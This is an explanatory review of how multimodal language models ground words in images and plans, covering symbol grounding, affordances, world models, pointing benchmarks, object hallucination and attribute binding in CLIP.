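# Grounding language models in vision and planning: how multimodal agents represent objects, attributes and affordances

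## What grounding, affordances and world models mean

Grounding means linking a word or symbol to the thing it refers to in the perceived world. The term comes from a debate in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning. Researchers in robotics and computer vision use it in a more practical sense, to mean getting a system built on a language model to connect what a person says with what a camera records, and to choose actions based on that connection.

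To follow the instruction "put the red mug from the table into the dishwasher", a robot must work out which part of the camera image is the mug, perhaps with a glass and a bowl beside it. It must attach "red" to the mug and not to the napkin underneath, a step that researchers call attribute binding. It needs the mug's position relative to the table and to its own arm. It needs to know what it can do with the objects, such as lift the mug by the handle and pull the dishwasher door down. It must also do these things in the right order, since a one-armed robot that picks up the mug first has no hand left for the door. And it should predict the result, including whether a plate already in the rack will be in the way.

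A system can manage one of these steps and fail at the next. In *From Perception to Action*, for example, Felicia, Bryant and colleagues (2026) distinguish associating images with text from having a metric grasp of geometry and physics. A model with only the first ability could name the mug correctly and still send the gripper ten centimetres to its left.

### The symbol grounding problem

The question of grounding is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) argued against the view that the mind is purely a symbol system. By this he meant a set of arbitrary tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer, which explicit rules combine by shape alone and which an observer can systematically interpret as being about something. But the observer supplies that interpretation, and nothing in the tokens themselves connects "mug" to mugs.

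Harnad illustrates this with a person who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown characters with other unknown characters, so the learner never arrives at a meaning. In a footnote, Harnad added that the entire body of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary, a point that is more relevant now that companies train language models on a large part of the written internet. He also didn't think that adding a camera would solve the problem, because he saw picking out the objects that symbols refer to as most of the problem.

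Harnad's proposed solution builds upward from the senses. It starts with iconic representations, which are analog copies of sensory input and are enough to tell two horses apart or judge how alike they look. Categorical representations keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from anything an observer might confuse with them, so the observer can identify a horse as a horse. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn these features. Names attach to these categories and can be combined to define new ones. For example, "zebra" is "horse" plus "stripes", so someone who knows both could recognise a zebra on first seeing one. "Red mug" combines names in the same way, provided the red and the mug shape belong to the same object.

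Researchers still dispute whether language models overcome the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restate it for systems that compute over vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of symbols. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and what it represents, as the central one. They argue that an internal state gets this connection by having the right causal and historical relation to the world. Some text-only models tuned on human feedback may already have that relation, and neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues instead that the models circumvent the problem by relying on text that people have already grounded through their own experience.

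No robot experiment will decide between these positions, because they differ over what gives an internal state its content. Harnad thought the problem concerned modelling minds, not AI in general, though he expected grounding to improve performance in robotics and machine vision. An engineer can leave open whether a model's words have intrinsic meaning and test whether the robot takes the right mug. For that purpose, the useful half of Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim is "not sufficient", because it gives engineers a reason not to assume that a model with a camera has its words attached to the right objects.

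### How a vision-language model takes in an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video as input and answers in text. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. An image must also be converted into vectors that the model can process as tokens.

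Google's Gemma 3 models, for which *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures, do it as follows:

1. The system divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into patches 14 pixels square, which makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches.
2. An encoder, a separate neural network with about 417 million parameters, turns the patches into vectors.
3. Averaging over neighbouring vectors shrinks the grid to 16 × 16. The 256 vectors that remain are the image tokens.
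4. A projection, in this case a single linear transformation, converts each image token to the length of the language model's word vectors, and the image tokens join the word tokens in one sequence.

Each image token therefore covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels. A mug 50 pixels wide at the far end of the kitchen may share its token with the table edge and the napkin. The encoder passes information between patches before the averaging. As a result, each token corresponds to a location but may also carry context from elsewhere in the image, according to *ConvCue* (2026). Designers choose how much detail to keep. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges only 2 × 2 blocks of encoder features into each token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The encoders in most Gemma 4 models have a maximum that ranges from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

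Attention then mixes the two kinds of token. In every layer, each token i produces a query vector qᵢ, and each token j that it can draw on offers a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The weight that i gives to j is proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), where d is the length of the key, and the weights sum to one. Token i adds the weighted sum of the values to its own vector. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole layer, leaving out some normalisation, as

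x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

where MLP is a small network that processes each token on its own. Image tokens and word tokens go through the same equations. If the query from "mug" matches the keys of the image tokens that cover the mug, those tokens dominate the sum and the vector for "mug" takes up visual information. In this form a token draws only on itself and what precedes it, so when the image comes before the question, the image tokens come out the same whatever the question is.

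Some recent models have no separate vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 multiplies raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels by one matrix and passes the result to the language model. *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (Harwath, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this model on 797 photographs with no caption, the right caption or wrong ones. The internal representation of the image stayed almost identical across these conditions up to layer 12 of 48, then diverged quickly. So the early layers act as an encoder without being explicitly designed as one, and the text has little effect on the image representation until later layers.

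Most VLMs, though, are built from existing parts. A developer uses the projection to connect an encoder already trained to match pictures with captions to a finished language model. Fine-tuning makes the parts work together by continuing their training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, adjusting the weights so that the wanted outputs become more probable. The developer may adjust the projection alone, a small set of added weights, or the entire model. The model's skills depend on the examples chosen. Questions about photographs teach the model to answer them, phrases paired with image regions teach it to locate things, and recordings of robot movement can turn it into a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements.

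Some linking of words to scenes arises even without examples of the link. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on transcripts of talk with children, and gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech. "Book" in the scene and "book" in the mouth were thus as different to the model as "book" and "fork". They then measured how much a matching scene helped the model predict the spoken word:

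G = average of log [ P(word | matching scene) / P(word | other scene) ]

Across 100 nouns the gain was positive, and word co-occurrence could not fully explain it. In one example the effect was traced to a single attention head, which carried information from "horse" in the scene to the point where the model had to produce "horse" in speech. LSTMs, an older type of network that compresses everything it has read into one running state, showed no such gain. The scenes in this first experiment were written text. The follow-up bears more directly on cameras because it used image patches, from an encoder that had never trained on language, and it found a similar pattern. Predicting "horse" from a scene with a horse in it is still much easier than choosing one mug out of three.

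### Affordances

Locating the mug is little use to a robot that cannot pick it up. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, the psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" for what the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". In robotics, the word now means an action that an object or place allows a particular agent to perform.

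An affordance depends on the particular animal or robot. Gibson held that a surface affords support if it is horizontal, flat, extended and rigid, with all four properties measured relative to the animal. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. A seat at an adult's knee height is too high for a small child to sit on. A human hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, unless it has a handle. Whether a mug is graspable likewise depends on the robot. A gripper that opens six centimetres cannot close around a mug eight centimetres wide, though it can take the handle or pinch the rim.

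Gibson also held that an affordance does not change when the agent's needs change. For him, a postbox always affords posting, and having a letter to send only affects whether a person pays attention to it. Earlier psychologists had thought that the postbox invites posting only when one has a letter to send. Perception of an affordance can be wrong, as when a person mistakes a closed glass door for an opening and walks into it. A test of a robot therefore has to distinguish what the gripper can do with the mug from what the system predicts it can do.

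Gibson thought that animals perceive what a thing affords directly, without first classifying or labelling it. Most language-based systems instead tend to infer what an object affords from its label. For example, a system might classify an object as a mug and infer that it has a handle to lift it by. This draws on a great deal of general knowledge, but it can mislead when the mug in view has lost its handle.

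### World models and plans

"World model" has two meanings. The older one is a description of the present state. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presented a planning program whose world model was a collection of logical formulas. For the kitchen, these might include on(mug, table), closed(dishwasher) and empty(gripper). Each is a predicate, a statement about the scene that is either true or false.

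In the other use, a world model predicts the next state from the present one and an action:

s' = f(s, a)

If s contains the three statements above and a is "pick up the mug", then in s' the gripper holds the mug, the mug is no longer on the table, and the dishwasher is still closed. Facts that stay the same, like the last one, are easy to overlook. Harnad mentions scene-understanding programs that answered questions fluently but turned out to allow for a telephone vanishing when its user hung up and left the room. Since a mug can slip, many authors replace the function with a probability, P(s' | s, a). *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds that the agent rarely observes the full state. For example, a closed dishwasher may be full, but the robot can't see inside and has to act on a belief about it.

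The split between the two uses recurs in the recent literature, and the survey *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (2024) sorts the whole field by it. The Shanghai team want understanding to come first and prediction to serve it, arguing that a video generator can produce a convincing future and still lose track of whatever is out of sight. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) instead defines a world model by prediction alone, so s may consist of pixels, objects, symbols or learned vectors. The two uses depend on each other, because f needs some s as input and what s must contain depends on what is being predicted. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a logo on a cup, which is irrelevant to whether the cup will spill but essential if the logo identifies a chemical. Similarly, the mug's redness matters for choosing which mug to take but not for how to grip it.

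A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a start state to a goal. Formally, the planner looks for actions a₁, …, aₙ such that applying f to the start state s₀, and then to each result in turn, ends in a state where the goal is true. For the mug, the plan could be "open the dishwasher", "pick up the mug", "place it in the rack". Each action has preconditions. Opening the door requires an empty gripper, so a one-armed robot that picks up the mug first cannot open the dishwasher while holding it.

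### From explicit symbols to learned vectors

Engineers have implemented these components in very different ways. One of the earliest systems, Terry Winograd's SHRDLU of 1968, took typed commands about blocks in a simulated world. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the program itself fixed what "red" and "block" corresponded to. SHRDLU had no camera, so it could not misperceive the blocks.

Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, arranged later work on a spectrum. At one end, systems translate an instruction into a formal language that people designed; at the other, they map it through learned vectors to movement. The mug instruction would look something like this along the way:

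| What the system produces | The mug instruction in that form |
|---|---|
| Temporal logic | A formula stating that the mug must eventually be in the dishwasher |
| Planning language (PDDL) | A start state, a goal, and the allowed actions with their preconditions and effects |
| Program code | A script that calls functions for finding, grasping and placing |
| Predefined skills | "Open dishwasher", "pick up mug", "put mug in rack" |
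| Subgoal image | A generated picture of the mug standing in the rack |
| Gripper poses | A series of positions and angles for the gripper |

Outputs at the top of the table specify what should be true and leave a planner to work out how to achieve it. Outputs lower down increasingly spell out the steps themselves. Cohen and colleagues give the example of "avoid the red room", which can be written as one short formula in logic, whereas the equivalent list of moves depends on the layout of the building.

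Formal languages need less training data, and software can check a plan against its specification. But somebody has to write the vocabulary, and an instruction to handle the mug gently is lost if the vocabulary has no term for gentleness. Learned vectors are not limited to a written vocabulary, but they need far more data and make it harder to explain a failure or guarantee safety. According to the survey, the language models of 2022 and 2023 worked better when they translated a request into PDDL for a conventional planner to solve than when they planned alone, although their translations were weak on numbers and spatial relations.

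Many systems mix the two. SayCan combines a fixed list of skills with learned estimates of whether each will succeed, PaLM-E feeds images and text to one model that outputs actions from a limited vocabulary, and RT-2 maps images and words to gripper movements. The mix affects where a grounding error shows up. In a formal system, separate detectors tie the symbol "mug" to the camera image, and if they pick the wrong mug, the planner will produce a provably correct plan for that mug. An engineer can find this mistake by inspecting the symbol, but a system that uses vectors from end to end may have no single place to inspect.

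## Locating the object a phrase refers to

To find the object that a phrase such as "the red mug" refers to, a model has to map the phrase to a location in the image. Image encoders are usually trained to match images with captions. This training is not enough for locating objects, so the language model also has to learn to give locations as answers.

### Matching pictures to captions

The best-known encoder trained on captions is CLIP, from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. One network turns each image into a vector, and a second network turns each text into a vector of the same length. In a batch of N image–text pairs there are N × N possible pairings, and CLIP has to pick out the N real ones. With every vector scaled to length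 one, the score for image i and text j is

sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / τ

where uᵢ is the image vector, vⱼ is the text vector, and τ is a learned number called the temperature. A lower temperature exaggerates small differences in similarity. The loss is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm scores the choice of a caption for each image, and the second scores the choice of an image for each caption. Suppose a photograph of the mug has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.25 with "a blue mug on a shelf" and 0.10 with "a dog on a beach". At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the right caption gets a probability of about 65%, which adds 0.44 to the loss before averaging. Training lowers the loss by raising the first similarity and reducing the other two. This example uses three captions, but CLIP's training batches held 32,768 pairs.

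Radford and colleagues chose this task partly because it is easier to predict which whole text belongs to an image than to predict the text's exact words. The formula has no term for position. Each image enters the loss as a single vector, so the encoder only has to encode that a mug is present somewhere. As a result, CLIP can rate a kitchen photograph as a better match for "a red mug" than for "a red kettle", but it has no output for where the mug is. It also tends to confuse a red mug on a blue napkin with a blue mug on a red one.

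The encoder is still useful for locating things because each of its patch vectors belongs to a known position. Molmo, a family of open VLMs from the Allen Institute for AI, uses these vectors. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) mostly used CLIP's encoder. They passed the patch vectors from two of its inner layers to the language model.

### Boxes, masks and points

A VLM can mark an object in three main ways. A bounding box is a rectangle given by four numbers, and the box around a mug also takes in the patch of table visible through the handle. A mask marks every pixel that belongs to the mug. A point is given by two numbers and indicates which mug is meant, but not how big it is.

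Points are the quickest of the three for people to annotate, which is why Deitke and colleagues built their training data from them. Other software can recover the missing shape. *MolmoPoint* (Clark, Yang and colleagues, 2026), for example, passed its model's points to SAM 2, a segmentation model that returned masks. Masks are also used to score points. *Gemini Robotics* (Google DeepMind, 2025) counts a point as correct if it falls anywhere inside the object's mask, so a point on the mug's rim scores the same as one on its base, although the difference would matter for gripping it.

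Molmo learned to point from a dataset called PixMo-Points. Annotators pointed at something in an image, described it, and then pointed at every other instance of it. This produced 2.3 million questions paired with points, from 223,000 images. The researchers also collected examples in which the described item was missing, so that the model could learn not to point in those cases.

Molmo writes its points as ordinary text, with coordinates from 0 to 100. For a mug right of centre, the training answer might contain the numbers 63 and 41, and the model learns to predict those digits as it does words. Nothing in its design links the digits "63" to the image tokens at that position, so it must learn the connection from examples. Deitke and colleagues saw that the model learned pointing more slowly than question answering and gave pointing extra weight in training. When there are several mugs,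 Molmo numbers its points from top to bottom and left to right, so it can count by pointing.

MolmoPoint drops the digits. Its predecessor Molmo2 needs eight tokens for a point (six digits and two spaces), while MolmoPoint needs three:

1. The first token produces a query vector, which the model compares with a key from every image token. The best match is a square of 28 × 28 pixels.
2. The second token selects one of the four encoder patches in that square, each 14 pixels wide.
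3. The third selects one of nine positions in the patch, which gives a precision of about 4.7 pixels.

The first token can select a "no more points" option instead of another location. When Clark and colleagues removed that option, the share of video answers with far too many points rose from 3.6% to 10.3%.

In March 2026, MolmoPoint-8B scored 70.7% on PointBench, a test of pointing, against 68.7% for Molmo2-8B, which had largely the same training data. People score 89.1%. On PixMo-Points, MolmoPoint had an F1 score of 89.2, which combines the share of objects found with the share of points that are correct. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.8 and GPT-5.2 scored 31.6, but the Molmo models had trained on data from the same collection as the test.

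Scores on PixMo-Points also depend heavily on who runs the test. Clark and colleagues report an F1 of 74.5 for the older Molmo-72B. *Gemini Robotics* reports an accuracy of 12.5% for the same model and 49.5% for Google's own Gemini Robotics-ER. The scoring rules differ, and both organisations were comparing their own models with a competitor's.

### From a point to a pixel

Google's robotics models also write points as text, but with the vertical coordinate first and on a scale from 0 to 1000. In Google's *Spatial reasoning* guide for developers, whose examples now call a preview of the newer Gemini Robotics ER 2, one sample answer places a "small banana" at [376, 508]. If the image is 1280 pixels wide and 720 high, the conversion is

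x = 508 / 1000 × 1280 ≈ 650

y = 376 / 1000 × 720 ≈ 271

so the banana is 650 pixels from the left edge and 271 from the top. A programmer who assumed the usual order, with x first, would get (481, 366), which is 194 pixels away and could easily be on another object. The scale also limits precision, because one unit is 1.28 pixels across and 0.72 pixels down.

### Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on 14 April 2026. It is a VLM that locates objects, plans, and checks whether a task is finished, and it can call on other models to move the robot. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) illustrate the model's pointing with a photograph of tools. The model correctly found two hammers, one pair of scissors, one paintbrush and six pairs of pliers. The prompt also asked for a wheelbarrow and a Ryobi drill, which weren't in the picture, and the model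 pointed at neither. The previous version, ER 1.5, miscounted the hammers and paintbrushes, missed the scissors and pointed to a wheelbarrow that wasn't there. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, came close to ER 1.6 but did worse on the pliers. The developer chose this single picture to illustrate the improvement, so it doesn't establish how common the improvement is.

Reading instruments is a harder use of pointing, and for this Graesser and Xu give success rates:

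| Model | Instruments read correctly |
|---|---|
| ER 1.6 with zooming and code | 93% |
| ER 1.6 alone | 86% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 67% |
| ER 1.5 | 23% |

The model reaches 93% by zooming in on the gauge, pointing to the features it needs, and running code to work out the proportions. For instance, if the marks for 40 and 60 are at 100° and 140° on the dial and the needle is at 130°, the reading is 40 + 20 × 30/40 = 55. The 93% comes from the developer's own tests, and the announcement doesn't give the number of instruments.

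### Why models report objects that are absent

If a robot looks for a red mug on the table but the mug is already in the dishwasher, its vision-language model (VLM) should not return a point in the image. VLMs often report the missing object anyway. This error, called object hallucination, has at least three causes.

Some objects usually appear together, and the objects that models wrongly report in a picture often fit these patterns. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, had four models describe photographs from MSCOCO, a dataset with labels for 80 kinds of object. Depending on the model, 42% to 55% of the objects it invented were among the ten most common in the dataset. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often accompany a dining table.

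Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, found the same kind of error on a much larger scale. They searched a web dataset for photographs in which a VLM reported an object that a separate object detector did not detect. Across 380 kinds of object, they collected more than 950,000 such images in over 19,000 groups. One model reported a water cannon in pictures of fireboats, which makes sense, since many fireboats carry one. The same model also reported leopards in pictures of beads. The researchers suggest this may be because some leopard-patterned beads are called "leopard beads".

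Another cause is a bias towards "yes". When Li and colleagues asked five models whether particular objects were present, three of them said yes at least 95% of the time, although the right answer was no in half the cases. One of these, MultiModal-GPT, said yes to practically everything. Its accuracy was 50% and its F1 was 66.7, the same scores it would have got by always answering yes without looking at the image. Newer models are much less biased. Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested 17 open models on the same kind of question in *RePOPE* and found average yes rates between 40% and 58%.

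The third cause is that a model can perceive the image but give it too little weight relative to what the text suggests. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, tried to separate this from a failure to perceive the object. They generated 124 scenes, each containing an object that didn't belong there, and asked models whether it was present. In one condition they cropped the image around the object to make it more visible. In another they kept the image unchanged and added a sentence to the prompt, such as "I am certain there is no object in the image". They also erased an expected object from each scene to test whether models would still report it.

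InternVL2.5-78B, an open model, recognised the odd object in 87.9% of the cropped views, about as often as GPT-5.2 (87.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (88.7%). But on an index of resistance to misleading text, where 100 is best, it scored 63.8, compared with 84.6 for GPT-5.2 and 81.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Its main weakness was therefore in resisting misleading text rather than in vision. The index doesn't isolate the effect of expectations learned in training, though, since a model may also accept misleading text just because the user sounds sure.

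### Measuring hallucination

The standard test for several years was POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. Models answer questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 photographs, with three present and three absent objects for each. The absent objects are drawn at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. InstructBLIP, the best of the five original models, scored 88.7% on the random version, 81.4% on the common-object version and 74.4% on the co-occurrence version, as the co-occurrence explanation predicts.

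POPE is now of limited use. Neuhaus and Hein checked its labels by hand and found that 9.3% of the objects it lists as present are not in the picture, and another 13.8% are debatable. Many models also already get more than 90% of both the present and the absent objects right. Some pointing tests don't measure whether a model can refrain from pointing when the object is absent. In *Point-It-Out* (2025), for example, the prompt for Molmo includes a note that the object always exists.

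A newer test shows that the problem persists in a harder form. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as the handle of a mug or the front wheel of a bicycle. They then asked whether that part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The test has 452 edited photographs, each with its original as a control. The researchers queried nine models on 3 and 4 October 2026:

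| Model | Removed part reported as not visible | Part reported as visible in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.1% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 60.4% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 54.2% | 98.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.9% | 99.8% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 46.2% | 97.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 45.1% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42.7% | 99.1% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 39.6% | 96.2% |
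| People | 97.6% | 100.0% |

The figure for people is slightly inflated, because the researchers redid an edit when most annotators failed to notice the missing part. The gap between people and models is still very large, and all nine models failed on the same 73 photographs.

The right-hand column can't rule out a yes-bias, since a model that always answered "visible" would score 100% there. But Luo and colleagues also asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming the missing one. After a correction for parts the models tend to leave out anyway, the detection rates were similar, at 40% to 67%, and the ranking was identical. So the errors don't depend on a leading question, and the models seem to fill in the parts a mug or a bicycle normally has.

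It is harder to establish whether the models fail to detect the missing part or detect it but don't use that information in their answers. Luo and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell edited photographs from originals in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. They scored it by how often it ranks an edited picture and an original in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe scored between 0.89 and 0.94 from the second layer on, while the model's own immediate answer scored 0.82. This suggests that some of the information is lost before the model answers. However, the probe may be detecting traces of the editing software, because a related probe did just as well on a region of the image far from the missing part.

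### What reduces it

The most direct remedy is to train models on images that don't contain the object named in the phrase. Molmo's training data includes such examples for this reason, and Augustin and colleagues reduced hallucination in the vision-language model PaliGemma by fine-tuning it on the misleading photographs they had found.

Other methods push the model to rely more on the image. While teaching Molmo to write captions, Deitke and colleagues randomly disrupted its text tokens but not its image tokens, so that it would rely less on the preceding words. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024), reordering the image tokens and changing which tokens can attend to which raised accuracy on three versions of POPE by 5.5 to 7.9 points. In *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (2025), an added training loss steers the model's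 attention towards the part of the image that contains the answer. Both the attention maps and the answers improve in the paper's examples.

Prompts also help models notice missing parts, but they increase false denials, in which the model says a part is missing when it is there. When Luo and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-8B to act as a careful visual inspector and reason step by step, it noticed 45.6% of the missing parts, up from 29.4%, but its false denials rose from 2.9% to 7.5%. Adjusting the model's internal activations had the same drawback. The strongest adjustment raised detection from 27.9% to 65.2% and false denials from 2.8% to 21.8%. If a study reports only the detection rate, its method may just have made the model say no more often.

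A robot could use an object detector to check a model's answer. Luo and colleagues simulated this by telling each model, after its first answer, that a detector had not found the part. Detection of the missing part rose by 6 to 30 points, but between 44% and 85% of the original errors remained. The simulated reports were always correct, but real detectors make mistakes. When the researchers ran three real detectors on the same photographs, the best, OWLv2, still reported the missing part as present in 74% of the edited images at its default setting.

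## Attaching attributes to the right object

A picture of a red square beside a blue circle has the same colors and shapes as a picture of a blue square beside a red circle, so a system that records only which features are present can't tell the two apart. Cognitive scientists call the task of working out which features belong to the same object the binding problem.

### Measuring binding

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, treat binding as an amount of information. They describe each scene with two lists. The feature code F marks every possible feature, such as "red" or "square", as present or absent. The object code O does the same for every possible object, such as "red square". If Z is a model's internal representation of the image, the binding information in Z is

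I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which objects are present, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known.

If only the two pictures above can occur and both are equally likely, H(O) is 1 bit, the equivalent of one yes-or-no question. F is identical for both pictures, so a representation Z that records only F is identical too. H(O | Z) therefore stays at 1 bit and I(O; Z) is zero, however accurately the model registers colours and shapes.

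With more possible scenes, the features alone can give away part of the answer. Add a third equally likely picture, of a green square and a blue circle. A features-only code recognises this picture by its green, which removes 0.92 of the 1.58 bits of uncertainty without any binding. Huang and colleagues therefore also define a version conditioned on the features, which subtracts that contribution:

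I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

For the features-only code, this gives 0.92 − 0.92 = 0.

To apply the definition, they generated images that each held 18 coloured shapes, drawn from 8 colours and 8 shapes. They then trained probes to predict which of the 64 possible objects were in each image from the activations of DINOv2-Large, an encoder that learns from images without captions. The total uncertainty was 39.9 bits per image. Like many encoders, DINOv2 produces a summary token for the whole image alongside the tokens for individual patches, and the two differed greatly:

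| What the probe could read | Binding information | Share of the total | Share beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | 19.4 bits | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All image tokens | 36.8 bits | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The summary token's score also depended on the type of probe. The 42.4% comes from the best probe, a deep network. On the same measure, a linear probe, which can only add up evidence from separate numbers, reached 0.8%, and a probe that could also multiply pairs of numbers reached 37.9%.

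These results suggest that a VLM, which usually passes image tokens to its language model, starts with most of the information it needs. But a probe shows only that the information can be decoded, and the language model may not use it. The scenes also contained only flat shapes that never overlapped. In a test with rendered 3D objects and a more compressed representation, the share beyond features fell from 58.7% to 45.0% as the camera moved lower and objects hid more of each other.

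### CLIP's binding failures

CLIP reduces each image and each caption to a single vector, so it can't use the image tokens when it matches the two. Researchers documented the consequences in 2022 with two benchmarks.

*Winoground* (2022) tests whether a model can match images to captions that use the same words in a different arrangement. It has 400 sets of two images and two captions, according to *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023). If s(c, i) is the model's matching score for caption c and image i, and c₁ belongs with i₁ and c₂ with i₂, a set counts towards each score as follows:

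- Text score: s(c₁, i₁) > s(c₂, i₁) and s(c₂, i₂) > s(c₁, i₂)
- Image score: s(c₁, i₁) > s(c₁, i₂) and s(c₂, i₂) > s(c₂, i₁)
- Group score: all four inequalities hold

Random scores would pass the group test one time in six. A model that ignores word order gives both captions the same score for any image, so it never passes. On the subset where both images come from the same series of photographs, people scored 91.3% on the group test and the tested version of CLIP scored 0%. On a subset with symbolic images, people scored 92.9% and CLIP scored 3.6%. These subsets are small, and the benchmark has other difficulties besides binding. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples needed complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording.

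The other benchmark, ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), has more than 50,000 test cases. A model has to pick the true caption for an image over versions with the attributes, relation or word order changed. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) summarises the original results as usually better than chance but far from satisfactory. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, who created ARO, blamed the training task in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022). CLIP learns by picking the right caption out of a batch. If a batch contains a photograph of a red mug on a blue napkin, it probably doesn't also contain the caption "a blue mug on a red napkin". The words "red", "mug", "blue" and "napkin" are then enough to find the right caption, so CLIP can do this without learning which colour goes with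 which object.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed adding such near-miss captions to the training batches as "hard negatives". *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) tested a version of this remedy on three open VLMs, using multiple-choice questions whose wrong options differ from the right one in a detail. For a colour question, one wrong option is the colour of another object in the picture. After fine-tuning, only LLaVA-NeXT-7B improved significantly on held-out questions of the same kinds, by 6.9 points. All three models improved on another benchmark's questions about spatial relations, but LLaVA-1.5-7B also became more likely to say yes when asked whether an object was present.

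Chodavarapu also asked the models the same questions with a plain grey image in place of the photograph. On colour questions, where guessing gives 33.3%, Idefics2-8B scored 77.1% with the photograph and 54.3% without it. LLaVA-NeXT-7B scored 79.0% and 40.0%. A high score on attribute questions can therefore come partly from knowing what colour things usually are. The problem was worse for questions about parts and wholes, such as whether the man is wearing the pants or the pants are wearing the man. On a larger set of these, six models scored between 66% and 95% without seeing the image.

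### What CLIP's vectors contain

It would be natural to conclude that CLIP discards the information about which features go together. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, found that much of it is still there. In scenes with two objects, CLIP's image vector is roughly the sum of one vector for each object:

f(scene) ≈ u(red square) + u(blue circle)

Subtracting one object's vector from a scene's vector and adding another's produced a vector that behaved like that of a scene with the second object in place of the first. A probe identified the objects in unedited scenes with 96% accuracy. Subtracting the correct object vectors reduced this to 1%, while subtracting vectors for objects that weren't in the scene had little effect.

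The trouble lies in how CLIP builds u(red square) from "red" and "square". If it simply added a vector for each feature, the two scenes would be indistinguishable, because

red + square + blue + circle = blue + square + red + circle

Multiplying the features within each object, then adding the results, distinguishes a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Suppose each feature is a single number instead of a vector, with red as 2, blue as 3, square as 4 and circle as 5. Adding all the features gives 14 for both scenes. Multiplying within each object first gives 2 × 4 + 3 × 5 = 23 for the first scene and 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22 for the second.

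CLIP's object vectors are not plain sums, and they don't seem to follow any other simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its features, then tested them on objects left out of the training data. Once training covered more than 30% of the possible objects, the predicted vectors contained the right separate features over 80% of the time, but for the image encoders they never contained the right objects more than 20% of the time. The researchers infer that CLIP largely memorises a vector for each combination of features. The image encoder and the text encoder can then memorise different vectors for the same object, which would explain why CLIP fails to match images with captions even though a probe on either encoder can recover the objects. This inference depends on the kind of network used to look for a rule, although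 two other standard methods gave similar results.

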